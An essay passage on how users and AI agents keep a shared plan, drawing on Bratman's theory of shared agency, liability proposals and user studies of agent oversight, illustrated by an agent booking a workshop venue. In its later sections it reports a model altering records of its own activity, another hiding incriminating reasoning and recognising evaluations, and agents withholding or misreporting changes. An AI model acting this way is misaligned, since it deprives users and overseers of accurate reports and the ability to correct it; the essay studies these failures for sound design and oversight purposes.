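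This seems a fair result, but the comparison with a contractor doesn't establish it. When a client isn't liable, the contractor normally is, and here the contractor is software. Yao passes the liability to the developer by comparing it to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools and sets no limits on them. That argument is about product design and doesn't depend on the contractor comparison. Also, Heyneman's immediate problem was that the organisers wanted money his agent had agreed to pay. Contract law determines whether the agent could bind him to pay it, and Yao's framework is about torts.

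The legal comparisons also don't fit together very well. In collaboration, the user is a client, who generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. In drift, the user becomes an employer whose liability ends when the employee goes off on a frolic, but a client has no such liability to lose. The developer's fault is also much the same in both cases, since the system let the agent take the harmful step without an adequate check. A court might settle most of the question by asking about that check directly.

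### Bratman's theory or his vocabulary?

Yao turns these checks into a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, with four requirements. Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences, the agent must describe it and get the user's confirmation. When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface must show the agent's sources and uncertainty. During long tasks, the agent must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goals. Whoever controls the records must keep a log that reveals any tampering. If the log is missing or selective, a court can hold that against them.

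Users can relax the first requirement by knowingly choosing an autonomous mode, which may reduce what they can recover. But permission to send replies automatically wouldn't cover sending false accusations.

Yao says the liability rules don't come directly from Bratman, but the definition of the standard draws more on his theory than this suggests, because it requires the system to enforce "the planning norms constitutive of genuine shared cooperative activity". Yao links confirmation to interlocking sub-plans, transparency to common knowledge, and periodic checks to mutual responsiveness. Logging has no counterpart in Bratman's theory and is included because courts need evidence.

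The other three requirements don't follow from Bratman's theory either. He denies that failing to meet the norms of shared intention is by itself a wrong to one's partner, so the duty of care has to come from tort law. The need for confirmation depends on how risky an action is, and risk plays no part in his conditions. He also doesn't require each partner's plan to include the other's means, so Ana can leave the caterer entirely to the agent as long as their sub-plans mesh. The old duties to keep within one's authority and pass on information would justify most of the same safeguards without any theory of shared intention.

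Yao leaves out a requirement of Bratman's theory that could have added something tort law lacks, namely that the two parties' sub-plans be compatible. In Bratman's theory, *intentions* interlock and *sub-plans* mesh. Yao's "interlocking subplans" covers only the first idea, that each party intends to reach the goal by way of the other's contribution.

The four questions can miss the problem with the distant room. Ana set a goal, and the booking serves it and fits the dates and budget. If the room is refundable, the agent arguably crosses no high-risk boundary and needn't ask her. If it isn't refundable, the agent asks, "Shall I book this room for 20 people on 10 and 11 June?" Ana, who doesn't know where the room is, says yes. Her confirmation is logged, even though the room is 40 minutes from her guests. Yao's periodic check might catch the problem, but only if it treats walking distance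 as one of her goals and includes her hotel booking in the comparison.

A standard built on mesh would require the agent to check each change against what Ana has already arranged. When asking her to confirm a change, the agent would then tell her, "This room is 40 minutes from the hotel you booked."

A €300 dispute may never justify a legal inquiry into the log. Yao accepts that strict liability may compensate people better where the evidence is unavailable, and that insurance or no-fault funds can help when the responsible party can't pay.

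### Rules that developers write

Some products already ask for confirmation. Yao cites Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that can require approval before they run commands or use the network. These controls deal with technical risks, but a sponsorship deal or a defamatory blog post might not pose any.

Both companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should act like a conscientious professional. Claude should keep within the scope of its task and authority, be honest about what it did and didn't do, and flag a course of action that seems mistaken while leaving the decision to its principal. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution also encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making choices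 that are clear and reversible.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on agreeing on the scope beforehand. The user and the model should both understand which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and what permissions it has. The model should also consider side effects its principals may not have expected, and communicate accordingly.

Under either document, Ana's agent should tell her about the distant room. The Model Spec comes closer to a rule about mesh because it covers side effects, and a hotel in the wrong part of town is a side effect of the booking. But both documents are mainly instructions for a model, which can fail to follow them. They might help Ana show that the company invited her to rely on the agent, though saying how a model should behave is a weaker invitation than promising that it will behave that way.

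*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a more general framework for delegation to people as well as to AI agents. It defines good delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, which also involves transferring authority and responsibility, making roles and intentions clear, and having ways to establish trust. The controls should vary with the task. Actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need stricter limits on liability and authority than a draft does. If a result is hard to check, the delegator needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Ana can easily check how far a room is from her hotel, but only if she knows which room the agent has booked.

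Tomašev and colleagues are particularly concerned about what organisation theorists call a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without questioning them. Suppose Ana's agent passes the venue search to a second agent, which passes the booking to a third. If the first handover omits "within walking distance", the other two agents receive a harmless instruction to book a room for 20, and each does exactly as told. Under the framework, agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a person.

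This would cover the case of the distant room better than Yao's confirmation rule, because a booking can be cheap and refundable but still ambiguous. It also requires more of the agent than stopping before every large payment. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to flatter users and follow instructions. Such an agent is least likely to speak up when Ana sounds sure.

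A firm that hires a human contractor can transfer some of the liability along with the job, because the contractor can pay damages and has a reputation to lose. If Ana's agent can't bear responsibility, giving it the task doesn't reduce anyone else's. The same is true when the agent passes the task to a second or third agent, so a longer chain makes a mistake harder to find without adding anyone who can answer for it.

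### What falls on the principal

Ana doesn't owe fair dealing to an instrument, but she has reason to do much of what that duty would require. If she changes hotels and doesn't tell the agent, she can hardly blame the company when the venue is too far away. If she gives the agent a payment card without a limit despite a clear and specific warning, Yao would count that against her.

She may also have to check what the agent tells her. If it says a hotel is five minutes from the guild hall and she books the hotel on that basis, she is the one following advice. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources. Ana presumably has a lighter duty when she books a hotel, and a lighter one still if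 the agent presents a guess as though it had looked at a map.

Her clearest duties are to her guests. She invited the speakers to Lisbon on 10 and 11 June, and they are relying on her, whichever software she used. If the venue moves, she should warn them in time and perhaps arrange a taxi. She can't warn them about a change that nobody has reported to her, so she has good reason to tell the agent to report every change of venue, and to check the booking herself before anyone travels. If she does neither and the speakers miss the first session, they can fairly complain to her, even if she has her own complaint against the company.

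## How AI agents and their users keep a plan shared in practice

Ana can tell her agent to report every change of venue, and she can check the booking herself. How well this works depends on what agents report and how carefully people check. Researchers have measured both to some extent.

Designers were using Bratman's theory for this purpose before people could delegate running a workshop to a language model. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) organised research on smart products, robots and software agents around the three features of Bratman's 1992 account. It turned these features into 11 questions for designers, on topics such as dividing up tasks and asking for help.

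It also describes a kind of cooperation that resembles much of today's delegation. Two flatmates agree that John will vacuum before work and Bob will mop in the evening. They fit their plans together in advance and then don't interact again. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation", and thinks full cooperation also requires each to respond to what the other does along the way. If Ana approves a plan and leaves the agent to run it, their cooperation is prepackaged at best, which may be enough until something disrupts the plan, such as the venue cancelling.

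### Agreeing the plan

Many programming tools now have a "plan mode", in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a separate planner that can read files but not edit them. The planner writes a plan with seven sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, files to create, steps, ways to check the result, and risks. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an agent that uses a web browser and lets the user edit the plan directly. Its designers expected that planning together would reduce later corrections and let users contribute knowledge the agent lacked.

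In February 2026, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues tested a plan mode for an AI agent in Excel (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). Twenty-four people each used the agent once with the plan mode and once without it, on open-ended tasks such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday. With the plan mode, they spent fewer turns correcting the spreadsheet (1.4 on average, against 2.2), but the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes, against 8.8). The finished spreadsheets were much the same.

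Most of the useful exchange came from the agent's questions. It asked 99, and the 24 participants directly answered 88. Only 10 participants changed the first plan it proposed, and only 2 edited the plan on the screen, although 14 said they liked being able to. An unedited plan is therefore hard to interpret, because the user's answers may already have settled everything that mattered, or the user may not have read the plan closely.

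In a larger experiment, people edited plans more often, but their edits did not always improve them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports on 248 people who did six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, with an agent built on GPT-3.5. About half of them could edit the agent's plans, and 104 of those 121 changed at least one. On a five-point scale, the plans averaged 3.8 when nobody could edit them, and 3.6 or 3.7 when people could. Editing improved a plan that had combined two currency trades into one step, but it made three correct plans worse.

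People also trusted bad plans. Three of the tasks came with a flawed plan, and between 79 and 97 per cent of the participants who couldn't edit trusted each one to produce the right outcome.

We can't infer a general rate of editing from the two studies, because people in the larger one had six plans to work on and earned a small bonus for each good one. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a newer one would presumably write better plans. But better plans wouldn't necessarily make users' edits more helpful, since people most consistently worsened the plans that were already correct.

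Ana's approval is therefore weak evidence that she has checked the plan. If the agent needs to know whether she would rather keep the dates or the short walk from the hotel, it will probably learn more by asking her than by waiting for her to edit the plan.

### Exchanging sub-plans

The approved plan doesn't name a hotel or a caterer, so Ana and the agent have to tell each other these details as they settle them. None of the seven sections in the coding agent's plan is specifically for what the user will do. By contrast, *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts the plan in a document showing the tasks, each party's role and the progress so far. The user and agent can alternate between planning and carrying out steps. Such a document would list "book hotel" under Ana's name.

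In many tests of conversational agents, only the agent can act, and the user just supplies information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tests agents in a setting where both can act. The agent helps a simulated telecom customer who has their own tools, so it has to guide the customer, much as a helpline talks a caller through changing a phone setting. Barres and Dong model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which roughly means that both parties act on the same situation, each sees only part of it, and the result depends on what both do.

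The agents did significantly worse when they had to coordinate with a user than when they controlled everything themselves. Ana's agent also has to coordinate with her, since it can book the venue but not her hotel.

An agent working with a person can produce a better result than one working alone. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), people and agents could act at any time without taking turns. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat agents working alone in 86 per cent of comparisons on travel plans, 74 per cent on analysing tables and 66 per cent on writing about related research. But communication errors occurred in 65 per cent of the cases with real users, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026).

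These results are consistent with those of Barres and Dong. A travel plan depends on what the traveller wants, so the traveller's help improves it. In the telecom test, the user takes over actions that the agent could otherwise have performed. In Ana's workshop, the agent both needs to know what she wants and depends on what she does.

Writing everything down in one place doesn't guarantee that both parties will understand it the same way. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that a plan can stay in a file after what it means for the work has changed. For example, if Ana's file includes the line "hotel booked, five minutes from venue" and the venue moves, the hotel is still booked but the distance is wrong.

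Lindley and colleagues also cite Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that giving agents files of background information raised their running costs without generally improving their success. They also cite Shaikh and colleagues, who found that language models did less than people to establish common ground in conversation and seemed to presume it instead. An agent that never asks whether Ana has booked a hotel yet may also be presuming common ground.

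### Noticing a change

Lindley and colleagues describe collaboration as a cycle in which partners build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. They illustrate the cycle with two studies of teams and with their own experience, but haven't tested its predictions. Still, it explains why a good plan isn't enough, since partners can't rebuild their understanding until someone notices that they have drifted apart.

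One task in *Plan-Then-Execute* shows how hard it can be to keep a plan shared. The agent's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got only 3 to 6 per cent of the trips right without supervision, and having people review each step raised that to only 22 or 23 per cent.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes making the agent check its own work at set moments. Before it carries out a plan, it must look for ambiguities and ask the user about any unresolved choice that matters. Before it reports, it must review its adjustments if a tool failed or it changed something material. It must also review its results if it carried out a plan, made 10 tool calls or worked for five minutes.

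If the agent replaced Ana's venue, this workflow would probably make it review the replacement. But the triggers cover only the agent's own work, so none of them would fire if Ana moved the hotel across town.

The method in *Task-State Governance* (2026) goes beyond the plan by rechecking the applications the agent has used, to confirm that the agent reached its target and left certain protected facts unchanged. Ana's hotel booking could be one of those facts. But the agent can book the distant room without altering her hotel booking. Doing so changes the distance between the hotel and the venue, so someone would have to list that distance as a protected fact too.

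### Missed changes, silence and false reports

An agent may fail to notice a change, notice it but not tell its principal, or report something false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed errors resembling all three in their first study, in which 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI. Each participant gave it three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and calculating what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

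In the recipe task, the person and the agent produced a wrong list in 5 of the 10 completed attempts. In most of these, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section of appetisers, although the section's heading was visible. A rule requiring honest reports wouldn't have helped, because an agent can't report recipes it never found.

The aquarium task went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. The agent had evidently detected that the price was missing, but only three of the six participants noticed the estimate. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Most users continued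 without knowing what the agent had assumed, regardless of what was in the log.

The pizza order went wrong in only one of nine attempts, but in that attempt the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to deceive anyone, and it may have had no record of the failed addition. The Mythos 5 incident, in which a model altered records of its own activity when challenged, is more serious.

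A tester can often tell these failures apart by what the agent does next. Suppose the venue emails Ana's agent to say that it has moved the workshop to another building. The caterer also needs the new address.

| Failure | Address the agent gives the caterer | What it tells Ana | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses the change | The old one | Nothing | Checking the venue's messages again |
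| It notices but doesn't report | The new one | Nothing | A requirement to tell her about each change |
| It notices and reports falsely | The new one | "The building hasn't changed" | Comparing its report with the venue's email |

If the agent gives both Ana and the caterer the old address, its report is false but probably an honest mistake. If it gives only the caterer the new address, it has used information that it kept from Ana.

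Developers have begun to publish tests of whether their models stay within their instructions. In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's system card also refers to a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI is assessing its own product, and a principal can't tell from a comparison with an older model how often the new one still exceeds its authority. Even an agent that never exceeded its authority could book Ana's distant room, because the room was within the terms she approved.

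Transformer, an AI news site, highlights less reassuring parts of the system card. According to OpenAI, Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It is also remarkably aware of when someone is evaluating it. Comparing its messages with its actions, as in the caterer example, avoids relying on its visible reasoning. But if the agent recognises a test, it may tell Ana about the move during the test and not in ordinary use.

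### Revising the plan together

Once Ana knows about the distant room, she and the agent still have to agree on what to do. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked it when the agent adapted the plan after running into trouble, but they wanted to see more clearly what had changed. Some wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. When the agent asked them to approve an action, the interface only let them accept or reject it, and some also wanted to suggest an alternative.

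Ana would want the same. If the agent asks her "Book this room?", her best answer may be "Yes, but I'll have to find a closer hotel, so hold the room until I have." If she only said yes, her guests would be in a hotel 40 minutes from the room, and she might lose the room by saying no.

*Task-State Governance* discusses Plover, a system that lets users revise part of a plan while keeping the completed steps as a fixed history. The history is useful because people can easily change a plan without undoing what they have already done under it. If Ana changes the dates to 12 and 13 June, the history will still show that the speakers have invitations for 10 and 11 June. The Excel agent let users carry out only part of a plan and then look at the result, which 6 of the 24 participants did.

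Users also change their minds. Several Magentic-UI users added to their orders or changed the format they had asked for after seeing what the agent produced. One received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was good enough. An agent can't always determine from the approved plan whether a result is acceptable, and sometimes users don't know until they see it.

Revising a plan together is harder if the user isn't involved in the individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that its coding agent, instead of asking the user to approve each action, now uses an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

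A room 40 minutes from the hotel isn't dangerous, so a check of this kind wouldn't stop the booking. The check can also change the plan, because when it blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another route and may use means that the user never saw.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, suggest recording responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the agent's actions. When a step fails, the system should coordinate with the people or agents involved, where appropriate, instead of only calling the model again. If the record showed that Ana was responsible for the hotel, the agent could respond to a failed venue booking by asking whether she had already paid for rooms. Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it.

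### Do users catch what agents miss?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways software developers oversee their agents. They set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. The more they let it act without approval, the more they depend on the other three.

People seem to grant more freedom as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its programming interface. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the figure rises above 40 per cent by the time users reach 750 sessions. The increase may reflect justified trust, more ambitious tasks or a better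 product, so it doesn't by itself show that people have become careless.

*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. If the agent starts most of these exchanges, users will depend heavily on it to recognise what it should ask about. Ana's agent won't ask about her hotel if it sees no connection between the hotel and the venue.

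Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch errors that nobody points out to them. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in the rest it had an error that the checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

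Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference to how many errors people fixed. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one regular user described how they stop checking: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

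A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden error came right after a task with a visible error, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task without errors came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The distant room is a hidden error of this kind. The booking confirmation arrives, the dates are right and the cost is under €6,000, so Ana has little reason to compare the venue's address with her hotel's. She won't notice the problem unless she does.

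A better display might prompt her to compare them. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people correct and incorrect results from completed tasks, with three kinds of summary.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | An explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
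| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A list of sensible searches for rooms in Lisbon might reassure Ana in the same way. A specification could instead include the line "Assumes that guests can travel 40 minutes from their hotel."

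The researchers then built an interface based mainly on the specification and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The estimates are rough with so few participants, but a clearer summary could apparently make people more confident without making them more accurate.

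### Feeling committed to an agent

A person can check an agent's work carefully without feeling any commitment to it. Fernandez Castro and colleagues help to explain the difference by distinguishing descriptive expectations from normative ones. If your friend always orders a beer and today she doesn't, your expectation was descriptive, so you may be surprised, but you won't blame her. If a friend on the subway doesn't give up his seat to an older person, your expectation was normative, so you may well blame him or ask him to justify himself. The researchers argue that commitments create normative expectations.

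People sometimes react to an agent as though they had a normative expectation of it. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study described "this level of annoyance where I'm like, why didn't you do that?" The question sounds like a demand for justification. But people also get annoyed at printers, so annoyance alone doesn't show that the participant thought the agent owed them anything.

It is harder to find out whether people feel they owe the agent anything. Lindley and colleagues cite research by Hanna and Richards on teams of people and virtual agents, in which shared understanding was associated with trust and commitment. We can't infer from this association whether understanding the agent led people to feel committed, or whether committed people tried harder to understand it.

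Participants in the Excel study tended to choose the plan mode when asked which mode made them feel more as though they and the system were "collaborating as equals". The question only compared the modes, so the difference may have been slight, and participants may not have felt much like equals with either. They had also received a longer introduction to the plan mode, which may have affected their answers.

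What people tell an agent also matters, because partners who feel committed should be inclined to report changes. Lindley and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people gave AI models little feedback, and what they gave was of low quality. Yet the Excel users answered most of the agent's questions. People may be willing to keep an agent informed but not think to do it unless asked. If so, Ana's agent should ask from time to time whether her arrangements have changed.

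If a user changed hotels without telling the agent, her silence wouldn't show that she feels no commitment, because she may not realise that the agent needs the information. A better test would let people abandon a task when nothing depended on their telling the agent. If they still told it they were stopping, and did so more often than people abandoning an ordinary booking form, they would be treating it somewhat like a partner. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's participants expected a stranger who had helped to push a car to say something before stopping.

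### What behaviour can show

Suppose Ana's agent does tell her that the new room is 40 minutes from her hotel. From that report alone, we can't tell whether the agent intends its bookings to mesh with hers or is only following a rule to report every changed booking.

A tester can separate these explanations by changing something the rule doesn't cover. While asking about lunch, Ana might mention that she has moved her guests to a hotel across town. None of the agent's bookings has changed, so the rule doesn't apply, but an agent that intends their sub-plans to mesh should check how far the new hotel is from the venue. The tester could then mention that a speaker uses a wheelchair, or that someone's train arrives after the first session. If the agent keeps adjusting to such details without specific instructions, it has at least the disposition that Bratman's condition about mesh describes.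 Because Bratman defines intention by what it does, that disposition is evidence of an intention.

The agent might still treat Ana's plans only as constraints on its own bookings. To check, the tester could give it information that matters to her part but not to its own, such as news that her hotel's lift will be out of service that week. A partner disposed to support her would tell her. An agent trained to volunteer useful information to anyone would do the same, so the tester should also check whether it volunteers such information to people outside the plan.

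Cohen and Levesque's theory suggests a different test, because it requires the agent to keep trying to inform Ana until they mutually believe what has happened. For example, if the agent's message about a cancelled workshop bounces, it could try another address or just mark the task as complete. Trying again would be evidence that the agent has the goal of informing her, but it wouldn't show that the agent has the beliefs about her beliefs that the theory also requires.

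Behaviour can show that both parties openly expressed readiness to commit themselves, which is a large part of what Gilbert requires for joint commitment. It can also show that Ana makes demands and that the agent responds to them. But two parties can act as though one owes the other something when neither does, so no amount of this behaviour would prove that the agent can owe Ana a room.

All these tests become less informative if the agent can recognise them. Observing its ordinary work partly avoids this problem, but the observer has less control over what changes and may not know what the agent has noticed. User complaints will also tend to undercount the cases where the agent noticed a change and said nothing, because users who never hear about a change can't complain that they weren't told.
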